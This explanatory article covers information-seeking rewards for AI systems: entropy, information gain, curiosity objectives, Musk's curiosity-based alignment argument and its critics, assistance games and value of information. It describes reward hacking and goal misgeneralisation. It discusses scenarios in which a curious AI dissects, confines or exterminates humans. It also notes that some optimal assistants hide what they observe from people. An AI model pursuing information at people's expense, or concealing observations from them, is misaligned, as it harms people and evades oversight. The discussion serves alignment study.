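# Information-seeking as an objective for AI systems: how it can be gamed and how it generalises as capability grows

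## What it means to reward an AI for learning what others want

An information reward is a reward an AI system gets for becoming less uncertain about something, which here is mostly what a user, a customer or another AI system wants. Roboticists have used the idea to choose which questions a robot should ask its owner, and dialogue researchers have used it to train systems that ask before they act. Since 2025, researchers have also used it to train large language models. An informal post on the forum LessWrong, *curiosity as a solution to agi alignment*, goes further by proposing curiosity as an objective for a general AI, though its author grants that curiosity alone would not be enough.

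Rewarding an AI for learning what people want is appealing because nobody knows how to write down the goal it should pursue. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that an objective covering everything people care about is so hard to specify that a system will in practice optimise a proxy, and that the best outcome by a nearly correct proxy could still be a disaster by the true standard. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that people probably cannot state their preferences in full on broad questions, and may have reasons to misstate them where interests conflict. A system that keeps learning what people want therefore looks safer than one with a fixed goal, since it has a reason to ask and has not yet settled on an answer. How much safer it is depends on exactly what the designers reward.

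### Agents, policies and beliefs

Terms such as "reward" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives an observation, updates its internal state and acts again. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its internal state into an action. The reward is a number attached to each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of these numbers.

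Now suppose that the right action depends on something the agent cannot observe, namely what a particular person wants. Call this unknown the preference parameter and write it $\theta$. It may be a single switch (mild food or spicy food) or a long list of weights on everything a person cares about. The agent holds a belief $b$, a probability for each possible value of $\theta$, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the person answers a question or does something revealing:

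$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

The update multiplies each old probability by how likely the answer would be if that value of $\theta$ were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the same update in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* for a language model that is unsure which type of user it is talking to, and say that a real system may only approximate it.

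The term $P(\text{answer} \mid \theta)$ is a theory of how people behave. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with a single parameter setting how reliably they do so, from choosing at random to always choosing the best action. If such a theory is wrong, the agent can become more confident in a false belief about what the person wants and still calculate that it has gained information.

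### How many bits an answer brings

To reward a fall in uncertainty, a designer needs a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is entropy, in bits:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\log_2 b(\theta)$$

A belief that is certain has an entropy of 0. A belief split evenly between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit.

Take a cooking assistant whose user likes either mild or spicy food, with even odds at the start. The assistant asks, and people answer this question correctly 90% of the time (sometimes they misread it). The answer is "spicy". Bayes' rule gives spicy a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and mild a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of the new belief is 0.469 bits, so the answer has removed 0.531 bits. Had the user answered "mild", the numbers would be the same with the tastes swapped, so 0.531 bits is also what the assistant should expect before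 it asks. This expected fall in entropy is the information gain:

$$IG = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H(\theta \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) starts from the answer instead, and computes the gain from a question to a human as the entropy of the answer minus the entropy it would still have if $\theta$ were known. The cook cannot predict the answer at all, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the cook knew the user's taste, slips and misreadings would still leave 0.469 bits. The difference is again 0.531 bits. Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between the answer and $\theta$.

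An unpredictable answer isn't necessarily informative. If the user answers by tossing a coin, the answer has 1 bit of entropy but the information gain is 0. If the user is right 60% of the time, the gain is only 0.029 bits. Robots that choose questions by information gain therefore favour questions whose answers are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the human to give, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out.

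Confusing unpredictable behaviour with informative behaviour can make a method fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Their learner had to choose the square of a small grid where the expert would start the next demonstration. The grid had water, mud and lava, whose penalties the learner did not know, and a "jail" square in one corner that nobody can leave. An earlier method looked for demonstrations in which the expert's actions were hardest to predict. It chose only demonstrations that began in the jail, where every action is equally pointless and the expert's choices are random. Choosing squares by expected information gain left less uncertainty about the rewards and led to policies that performed better.

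A third way to write the gain uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one belief $p$ lies from another belief $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

The KL divergence from an old belief to a new one is never negative, and it is zero when the two are the same. When a belief about two options moves from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.531 bits, the same as the fall in entropy. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives the expected KL divergence from old belief to new, the expected fall in entropy, and the mutual information as expressions for the same quantity.

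They agree only on average, though. Let the cook ask a second time, with the same 90% reliability and slips unrelated to the earlier ones. From a belief of 0.9 in spicy, this is what can happen:

| Second answer | Chance | New belief in spicy | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spicy" again | 82% | 0.988 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| "Mild" this time | 18% | 0.5 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
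| Average | | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

A contradictory answer raises the entropy back to 1 bit, yet by KL divergence it is the most informative answer possible. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) states more generally that a single observation can bring information and increase uncertainty at once, though the two measures are equal in expectation. A designer who gives a reward after every answer has to choose between them. If the reward is the fall in entropy, the cook loses reward when an answer makes it less certain. If the reward is the KL divergence, the cook gets nearly eight times as much for the contradiction as for the confirmation, even though the contradiction leaves it as uncertain as it was at the start.

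### From experiments to curiosity

The measure is older than machine learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to compare experiments, particularly when the experimenter wants to learn about the world and has no decision to make. Later statisticians showed that the measure also applies to a decision problem. If a forecaster is paid the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth, the expected improvement in her pay from seeing an experiment's result is exactly the information gain, as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) sets out. Bits therefore measure usefulness perfectly for an agent whose only job is to forecast under that payment rule. For a cook, or anyone else with something to do besides forecasting, the experiment that yields more bits may not be the more useful one.

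Reinforcement learning researchers took up related ideas under the name of intrinsic motivation or artificial curiosity, mainly to get agents to explore when the task rarely gave them reward. Wan and colleagues cite two well-known versions. In VIME, from 2016, the agent earns reward for reducing its uncertainty about how its environment works. In a 2017 method by Deepak Pathak and co-workers, it earns reward for reaching outcomes it cannot yet predict. Rewarding prediction error has a known weakness, which Murphy describes as the noisy TV problem. A screen full of static is always unpredictable, so the agent can keep earning reward by staying in front of it. Rewarding information gain avoids this in principle, because the agent learns nothing from static.

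The formulas stay the same when the unknown is a person's preferences rather than a fact about the world, but the behaviour they encourage may change. An agent rewarded for information about the world can earn that reward by studying people, but it can do so equally by studying beetles or the interior of a star. *What Does The User Want?* (2021) restricts its reward to actions that seek information from the user, and distinguishes it from rewards for curiosity or surprise, which serve general exploration.

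In practice, information about preferences overlaps a little with information about the world. The attributes that Wan and colleagues want their model to discover include a student's learning style and an exerciser's age, personality and injuries. An injury is a fact about the world, but it works as preference information here because it changes which recommendation suits that user, and it plays the same role in the mathematics as $\theta$.

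### Sole objective, bonus or means

Designers can put information in three different places, and an argument about one of them often fails for another.

An AI system's whole objective can be to gain information. *AIXIjs* (2017) presents a family of theoretical "knowledge-seeking agents", which pursue only knowledge of their environment. Part of their appeal is that no one has to invent a reward signal, since knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has fixed the set of possible worlds and the starting belief. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) takes curiosity, meaning the search for observations that most improve prediction, as the single core objective of human and artificial agents. Both papers concern information about the world. Few published proposals make information about preferences the only objective of a complete system, and the nearest cases are parts of systems. *What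 Does The User Want?* trains one policy purely on information gain about the user's wishes, while a separate policy handles the other moves in the conversation. This helps in practice because the questioning policy gets credit for a good question even when the dialogue as a whole fails.

More often information is a bonus beside a task reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{info}}$$

The designer chooses the weight $w$. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) uses a sum of this form. It works through an example in which rewarding information gain favoured the riskier action, then uses low remaining uncertainty as its information term instead. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains several models of what humans approve of and adds a bonus for visiting situations where the models disagree. Wan and colleagues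 give their language model a bonus at each turn for predicting the user better, in addition to a reward given only at the end of the conversation. They describe this bonus as potential-based shaping, which under certain conditions leaves the best policy unchanged.

Finally, an agent may seek information without being rewarded for it, because its objective is to help and it does not know how. Bajgar and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principles for this kind of machine: its only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon, 2024) studies an agent that knows neither its environment nor the human's preferences and incurs a cost for every question. Such an agent should ask when the expected improvement in its decisions, called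 the value of information, exceeds that cost.

The cooking assistant shows how much these designs differ. It has heard "spicy" once, puts the probability that spicy is right at 0.9, and has time for one more question before dinner. The question would yield an expected 0.211 bits of information. If information is the sole objective, the assistant asks, and its reward gives it no reason to cook. If information is a bonus, it asks when $w$ times 0.211 outweighs the penalty for the delay, so its behaviour depends on the weight its designers chose. If its only objective is to serve the right dish, and either mistake is equally bad, the question has no value. A second "spicy" would leave its plan unchanged, and a "mild" would return the belief to even odds, where spicy is still as good a guess as mild. The chance of a correct dinner is 90% whether or not it asks.

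### Goals pursued for themselves and goals pursued for their use

Philosophers distinguish terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues for what they help to achieve. Finding out what the user likes is a terminal goal for an agent that values only information, and an instrumental one for the cook that only wants to get dinner right. For an agent that gets a bonus for finding this out, it is one terminal goal among others, at least if the agent comes to value what its designers reward.

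Observers cannot easily tell from an agent's questions whether it wants to help people or exploit them. A swindler studies a victim's wishes as closely as a good host studies a guest's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information among the proposed "convergent" instrumental goals, those useful for a very wide range of final ends. Tarsney is cautious about how much this convergence allows anyone to predict, but it is enough to make an agent's interest in people weak evidence of goodwill towards them.

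Gaming, or reward hacking, is a failure in which a system gets high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers meant to teach. For example, an assistant that learned to ask questions during training might keep asking them of a user who has already explained everything.

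## The case for curiosity as an AI's goal, and the objections

The best-known proposal to make an AI safe by making it curious comes from Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok. In an audio discussion on Twitter in July 2023, Musk argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be on humanity's side if it wanted above all to understand the universe. His reason, as quoted in Fortune (2023), was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than people.

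Musk preferred giving an AI the goal of curiosity to teaching it right and wrong. Blogger Scott Alexander's critique, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), quotes his two reasons: someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and an AI trained towards a moral ideal might flip into the opposite. Forum writers call this flip the Waluigi effect, after the video-game villain who is the opposite of the hero Luigi.

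Musk still holds this view. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* quotes a post from January 2026 in which he named eternal curiosity about "the deeper truth" and an appreciation of beauty as Grok's goals. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI must be curious and must exist to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to spread and last. He said it will also be curious about where humanity goes next, but he called these predictions "only probabilities".

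xAI's current safety framework does not rely on the argument. xAI (2025), in an earlier framework, described models that help people understand the universe better, and named loss of control as one of two major categories of risk. xAI (2026) gives the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". Its measures against loss of control are oversight of models, training against deception and sycophancy, and tests of AI agents in closed environments. Curiosity is not on the list. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in May 2026 that truth seeking means pursuing what is objectively true on the basis of evidence and logic. An AI could do that without taking any interest in people.

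Musk puts great weight on the AI's motives because he expects human control to fail. He told Patel that if there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be foolish to assume people could stay in charge. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report that Musk told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI beyond human control is inevitable.

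### The argument in steps

Musk has never laid the argument out formally in these statements, but it seems to need three premises:

1. The AI values understanding for its own sake, and goes on doing so as it becomes more capable.
2. People are among the most informative things it could study.
3. What is worth studying is worth preserving.

If all three premises hold, people are safe. A narrower version makes the AI curious only about what other agents want. It comes last here because it changes the second premise substantially and the third slightly, and raises a new problem.

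### Would the AI value understanding?

One argument for the first premise is that any sufficiently intelligent system would be curious, since a mind that never investigated anything would miss facts it needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that a capable system has to investigate things, but argue that it can do so whenever the information is worth the resources needed to get it, without enjoying the process or valuing knowledge in itself.

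One objection is that some discoveries have benefits nobody could have estimated in advance, as when a curious person pokes at an odd patch of soil and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system could study past cases, learn which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and set aside time for them without caring about discovery. A love of learning would not improve such a system's performance, just as a chess grandmaster would not play better for being fond of her pawns. Even an AI that started with a drive to explore might replace it with calculating what is worth investigating. They think this outcome is the most likely but not certain, and allow that language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

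Commenters on LessWrong have argued over the same point. One said that an AI without curiosity might fail to notice a fire hose, or a hot floor, while rescuing someone from a burning house. Another replied that a chess program doesn't need to be built to value its queen, because it can learn that losing the queen is generally bad. The second commenter still thought a curiosity drive was probably essential early in training, but expected the AI to stop needing it once it could reason about its own ignorance. If so, the drive is most useful before the AI reaches the level of capability at which Musk's argument depends on it.

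Musk can accept most of this, since he plans to build curiosity in rather than wait for it to appear. He then needs training to produce the right kind. Alexander doubts that anyone can do this reliably, because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose xAI rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and it goes off to uncover Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and an empty solar system would serve that goal well. It may be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated. Or it may be drawn to complexity as information theory defines it, and want to replace people with random noise.

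The noise example depends on which reward formula is used, since a reward for information gain would not favour noise. A better formula helps less with the other two examples, which concern what the AI learned in training rather than what its designers wrote down.

Choosing the formula is also hard. The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that people are curious about some truths and bored by others. A child may love dinosaurs but hate history homework, and most adults would rather hear gossip than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. Giving an AI this sort of curiosity would raise the alignment problem again, this time over what people find interesting instead of what they consider good. Designers would have to reconcile many people's interests, turn them into a training objective and check that the AI had adopted it.

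A defender might answer that a machine can compute curiosity but not goodness. A commenter on the 2023 forum proposal to align general AI through curiosity liked the idea because the machine can predict what it will observe after each action and earn reward for actions that teach it something. The commenter still thought curiosity a bad goal for a general AI at large in the world. But curiosity that is easy to compute does not make the machine especially interested in people. Giving it human interests would, but somebody must then decide whose interests to copy, and that same difficulty put Musk off programming morality.

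### Are people interesting enough?

Another commenter on the 2023 proposal defended the second premise better than Musk did with his comparison to asteroids. The argument is that an AI whose goal is to learn as fast as possible will tend to create complex systems that it has trouble predicting, and perhaps avoid destroying them. Life is more complex and harder to predict than lifeless matter, and intelligent life even more so.

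Patel objected to Musk that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot teach very little. He said wiping out humanity would free up resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, while the AI would lose the information that people carry and the chance to see how they develop. By this reasoning, it is enough for people to teach the AI more than it could learn by using their share of the resources differently, even if they aren't the most interesting thing in the universe.

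The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why the robots would be identical, since an AI that cares about variety can make them all different. He adds that a maximising AI compares humanity with every possible alternative, and rocks are about the easiest alternative to beat. Alexander similarly argues that after a thousand years of studying humans, an AI might well start to find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

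An AI that has studied a billion people will probably learn less from the next one, just as the cooking assistant expected to learn less from its second question than from its first. Alexander imagines an AI that dissects a few thousand humans to learn the basic principles and then runs simulations, perhaps as crude as those in the video game *SimCity*, whose citizens have little more than preferences about traffic.

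A defender of curiosity as a goal can say that humanity keeps changing, so an AI could never finish studying it. This fairly answers the claim that the AI would get bored, and it gives the AI a reason to keep some human population going. It gives much less reason to keep everyone alive, and hardly any to let people live as they please.

### Would it preserve what it studies?

Alexander's short answer to the third premise is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they returned to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

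A curious AI can also accidentally destroy what it would want to study. The commenter who thought a fast learner would favour living things conceded that it might be curious about what happens when it pokes them, or might kill people before discovering that they were interesting. An AI that learns by intervening can disturb things to get information that it could not get by watching them.

"Worth preserving" can mean several things. Preserving humanity as a subject of study requires only some living humans, or perhaps only good records of them. It does not require that every person survive, and certainly not that they be healthy or free. *Maximal curiousity is not useful* suggests that a curious AI might leave poverty and disease alone to see how people cope, and stop a few people from ageing to see how an immortal elite affects society.

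Patel raised the case of chimpanzees, which humans study but have no plan to spread across the planet. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. The comparison shows that a powerful species can spare a weaker one, but it is weak evidence that curiosity is the reason, since many people who want chimpanzees protected have no wish to study them. Life in a reserve would also fall far short of the expanding human civilisation that Musk hopes for.

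The question that Musk expects the AI to ask also poses a problem. Mowshowitz observes that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Suppose the AI thinks 1,024 futures for humanity are equally likely, so that its uncertainty is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. If it earns reward for any fall in that uncertainty, it can gain the 10 bits by watching history unfold for a thousand years, or gain them much sooner by making humanity extinct. A designer could try to reward only information about facts that the AI does not influence, but a superintelligence would influence the future of humanity.

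### Curiosity as one motive among several

Defenders of curiosity can combine it with other goals. Musk told Patel that he would also remind Grok to "expand human consciousness", a separate goal that does not follow from curiosity. The 2023 forum proposal compared an AI to a child, whose curiosity helps it learn how to survive but may also lead it to put a hand in the fire. A child also takes more than a decade to absorb adult values. The proposal therefore included penalties for harmful behaviour as a fail-safe, and suggested combining curiosity with a goal of living in symbiosis with people.

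Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for safety. But it is not obvious what curiosity adds to the safety of an AI that also has other goals. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI that cares about a man called Steve and is also very curious about what people say and do when they are on fire. If Steve's house burns, the AI's curiosity gives it a reason to watch instead of rescuing him. In the notation used earlier, its reward is $r_{\text{care}} + w\, r_{\text{info}}$, and it rescues Steve only if his welfare counts for more than $w$ times what it would learn by watching.

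Curiosity might still serve as a backstop if an AI's care for humans fails. A participant in the 2023 discussion defended it as a way to make total catastrophe less likely, but expected a curious AI to be "really really destructive" and leave at least one human alive. That would be only slightly better than extinction, and might not be better at all if the survivor were kept in a laboratory tank.

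Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. He could not reverse the choice if curiosity were its basic goal. Musk would presumably answer that nobody will be able to give orders to something vastly more intelligent than humans. The argument about curiosity doesn't settle whether such control is possible. But if Musk is right, a mistake in any of the premises would be permanent, so they need to be much more secure than "only probabilities" suggests.

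Curiosity also doesn't avoid Musk's two complaints about programmed morality. Whoever makes curiosity the goal is still choosing the AI's goal for everyone else. Alexander notes that if training could flip a goal into its opposite, it could also produce an AI that prefers boring moon dust to interesting humans. He doubts that the flip is a serious danger, but his main reason is only his own experience with one chatbot in 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard not to be a Nazi, and he had never seen it turn into one.

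### Knowing what people want and caring about it

In the narrower version, the AI is curious only about what others want. Hardly anyone has proposed this as a complete objective. Musk's proposed AI would be curious about the whole universe, and the one in the 2023 forum proposal would be curious about its environment in general. The closest published case is the questioning policy in *What Does The User Want?*, which is only one part of a dialogue system. The narrower version is still worth testing because it is the form of curiosity that looks most like kindness.

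Rewarding an AI for learning people's preferences answers some of the objections. Asteroids and random noise have no preferences, so the second premise becomes nearly true by definition (though lizard-people, who do have preferences, would also qualify). Killing people would also prevent the AI from learning more from them. But once the AI is certain what a person wants, it gets no further reward for studying them, and this is also when it is best placed to act on those preferences.

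The deeper trouble is that a helper and a con artist need the same knowledge. Let both hold the same belief $b$ about a person's preference parameter $\theta$. The helper chooses the action $a$ that is best for the person:

$$a_{\text{helper}} = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U_{\text{person}}(a, \theta)$$

The con artist chooses the action that is best for the con artist:

$$a_{\text{con}} = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U_{\text{own}}(a, \theta)$$

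Here $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the party named. Suppose the helper and the con artist each learn that an elderly woman would do anything for her grandson. The helper arranges a visit, while the con artist phones her, pretends to be the grandson's lawyer and asks for bail money. The formula for information gain contains $b$ but not either party's $U$, so both receive the same reward for learning about the grandson.

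Knowing what is right, or what humans enjoy, doesn't make an agent act on it. Alexander tells an old story that illustrates this, although he uses it to argue about the Waluigi effect. When Rabbi Elisha ben Abuyah grew angry with God, he broke the commandments in the worst possible ways, which he knew only because he had learned so much Jewish law. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It eats the same kind until the end of time, even though it knows that a human would find this boring.

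Patel pressed Musk on the same gap. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new science, so they must have sought the truth about physics, yet few people would have wanted their regimes to grow stronger. Musk replied that a scientist trapped in a system need not believe in it. That may be true of many of them, but in saying so Musk concedes that skill at finding the truth can serve whoever is in charge. Patel then asked why an AI that sought the truth in science would care about human consciousness, and Musk fell back on probabilities.

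One hope in the 2023 forum proposal was that a curious AI would learn the importance of empathy and cooperation by dealing with people. It might well learn that people value empathy, and that cooperation benefits it while people are strong enough to be useful partners. But a good con artist knows these things too, so learning them would not by itself make the AI care about people.

Learning about people's preferences still makes an AI better at helping, provided that something else makes it want to help. Another LessWrong commenter distinguished three kinds of curiosity: curiosity as a value in itself, curiosity as a by-product of planning under uncertainty, and curiosity about what one's own values really are. An AI with the third kind already has the goal of doing what people want but is unsure what that involves. If it learns that you prefer mild food, it has learned what its own goal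 requires, so it has a reason to cook mild food. Assistance games, in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows, formalise this idea.

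## Information as a means: assistance games and the value of a question

In an assistance game, the AI earns the same reward as the person but cannot see what that reward depends on, so it has to find out what the person wants. It gets no separate reward for information. Jessica Taylor gave an early account of agents that mix learning people's values with optimising for them. In 2014 Fern and co-workers studied an assistant that does not know its user's goal, but they treated the user as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a second player who can teach the AI, and later work builds on its definition of the game.

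They wanted to avoid a flaw in simple imitation. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that she wants coffee, but if it adopted her reward function as its own it would want coffee too. In an assistance game it wants her to have coffee. The game runs like this:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world $s$ and a preference parameter $\theta$. Both players know the probabilities, but only the human sees $\theta$.
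2. The human and the robot both see the current state, and each chooses an action, $a^H$ and $a^R$.
3. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, which may depend on both actions, and the players return to step 2.

Each player tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards. The robot chooses its actions based on the states and actions it has seen so far, so it has to work out $\theta$ from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can do equally well using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$ instead of the full history. They also point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although it includes no term for teaching or learning.

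Their example is an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes the mixed pair instead, the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. When both players follow the best joint plan, she makes the mixed pair whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

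The plan works because the robot interprets the mixed pair correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed it as if someone could program both players in advance, which they concede is impossible with a real person. An assistant for real people therefore depends heavily on its model of how people behave.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information, the improvement an agent can expect in its decisions, is measured in units of reward:

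$$VoI = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta) \mid \text{answer}\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the agent's expected value if it hears the answer and then takes the best action. The second is its expected value if it takes the best action now. Suppose an assistant is bringing someone tea or coffee, and the right drink scores 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant has no idea which she wants, its expected score from guessing is 0.5. If people answer this question correctly 90% of the time, the assistant can ask, serve whatever she says, and raise its expected score to 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.4.

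Now suppose the assistant already puts the probability of tea at 0.95. If she says "tea", its confidence rises to 0.99. If she says "coffee", tea is still the better guess, at about 0.68. The assistant serves tea either way, so the answer has no value, although it provides 0.115 bits of information. In this example, the value of an answer is its reliability minus the prior probability of the more likely drink, or zero if that is negative.

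| Probability of tea | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.456 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.211 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.115 | 0 |

As with the cook's second question, a helper has no reason to ask in the last two cases. An agent that is rewarded for bits of information, with no penalty for asking, asks in all four.

The same 0.115 bits can be very valuable when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose the 5% possibility is a nut allergy instead of a taste for coffee. A drink with almond milk has a payoff of 1 if she has no allergy and −20 if she has one, and a plain drink has a payoff of 0.5 in either case. Without asking, the assistant should serve the plain drink. If it asks and she says she has no allergy, almond milk has an expected payoff of 0.88, so the assistant should serve that instead. Asking raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.825.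 Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, draws a similar lesson from King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie may have been fairly confident that Midas meant what he said, but it should have asked, "are you really sure? even food?", because the harm from being wrong was so large.

A free answer can't be worth less than zero to an agent that decides well, because the agent can always ignore it. For this to hold, the question must change only what the agent knows, not its options or their payoffs (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*). A question that irritates the person or changes her mind about what she wants does not meet these conditions.

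### Asking, watching and waiting

An assistant can also learn without asking. Suppose that if it waits a minute, it will see which cupboard the person opens, and that this reveals her choice of drink with the same 90% reliability. The delay costs 0.1, while interrupting her with a question costs 0.2. These are its expected payoffs:

| | Tea at 0.5 | Tea at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the likelier drink now | 0.5 | 0.95 |
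| Ask, then serve | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Wait and watch, then serve | 0.8 | 0.85 |

When the assistant is unsure, it should wait and watch, and when it is confident, it should serve the tea. If the person is about to leave the room, it should ask, because there will be nothing to watch. Asking and waiting both follow from the goal of serving the right drink, so neither has to be specified separately. An assistant rewarded only for the amount of information it gains would be indifferent between asking and watching, because each gives it the same information.

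The assistant can also act first and let the person correct it. If she will send back a wrong drink, and replacing it lowers the payoff by 0.3, then serving at once has an expected payoff of 0.85 even when the assistant has no idea which drink she wants, which is better than waiting. So a good assistant may ask very few questions when mistakes are easy to fix.

The incentives to watch and to ask both depend on the assistant being uncertain, so they weaken as it becomes more certain. They also don't guarantee that it will be open with people. In some assistance games, the best assistant hides what it has observed so that the person's choices reveal more about her preferences.

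### When every question has a price

An assistant that makes thousands of decisions has to limit how many questions it asks. Jeon and Benjamin Van Roy built a small model of this problem. At every step, an agent can either try one of several options or ask the person about one. Each option produces one of two outcomes with an unknown probability, and the person's preference between those outcomes is also unknown. Each question reduces the agent's reward by 1, which is as much as the best possible option could earn in a step. The agent never sees its own reward, so it can learn what the person likes only by asking.

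Jeon measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less total reward it gets than if it had always taken the best option. If regret grows in proportion to time, the agent never stops making choices that lower its reward. An agent that asks questions at regular intervals forever has this problem, because each question still lowers its reward after the answers have stopped being useful.

Jeon considers an agent that first gathers as much information as it can and then stops learning, and compares it to current practice, in which companies collect human feedback before they release a model and then deploy it without further exploration. While gathering information, the agent studies bad options as thoroughly as good ones. Once it stops, there is always some chance that it has settled on the wrong option and will never find out. In simulations with 16 options, Jeon let the agent explore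 for 3,200 or 16,000 steps, enough to take each action about 100 or 500 times, and it still missed the best option in a significant number of cases.

Thompson sampling, a standard method for problems like this, fails for the opposite reason. It chooses each action with the probability that that action is best. Asking always loses 1 and trying an option never loses anything, so asking is never the best action and the agent never asks. It therefore never learns what the person likes and chooses among the options at random forever.

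The method that worked, information-directed sampling, chooses actions to make this ratio small:

$$\frac{(\text{expected reward given up})^2}{\text{information gain}}$$

Asking a question loses reward, which raises the numerator of the ratio, but it may bring enough bits to be worthwhile. Once the agent knows roughly which options are good, a question brings fewer bits and acting gives the lower ratio. Jeon proved that the agent's regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps, and in the simulations it grew roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The agent still values bits, but weighs them against the reward it gives up to get them. This is a toy problem, and Jeon does not claim that its reward function is reasonable in other settings.

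### Language models that work out whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied the value of information to language models with a program called REVOIR. In their question-answering experiment, the model lists five guesses at what the user might mean and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation. It then proposes five questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the user's reply, revises its belief and estimates how good its final answer would be. It asks the best question if the expected quality of its answer, minus a penalty for the burden on the user of reading and replying, is higher than if it answered straight away.

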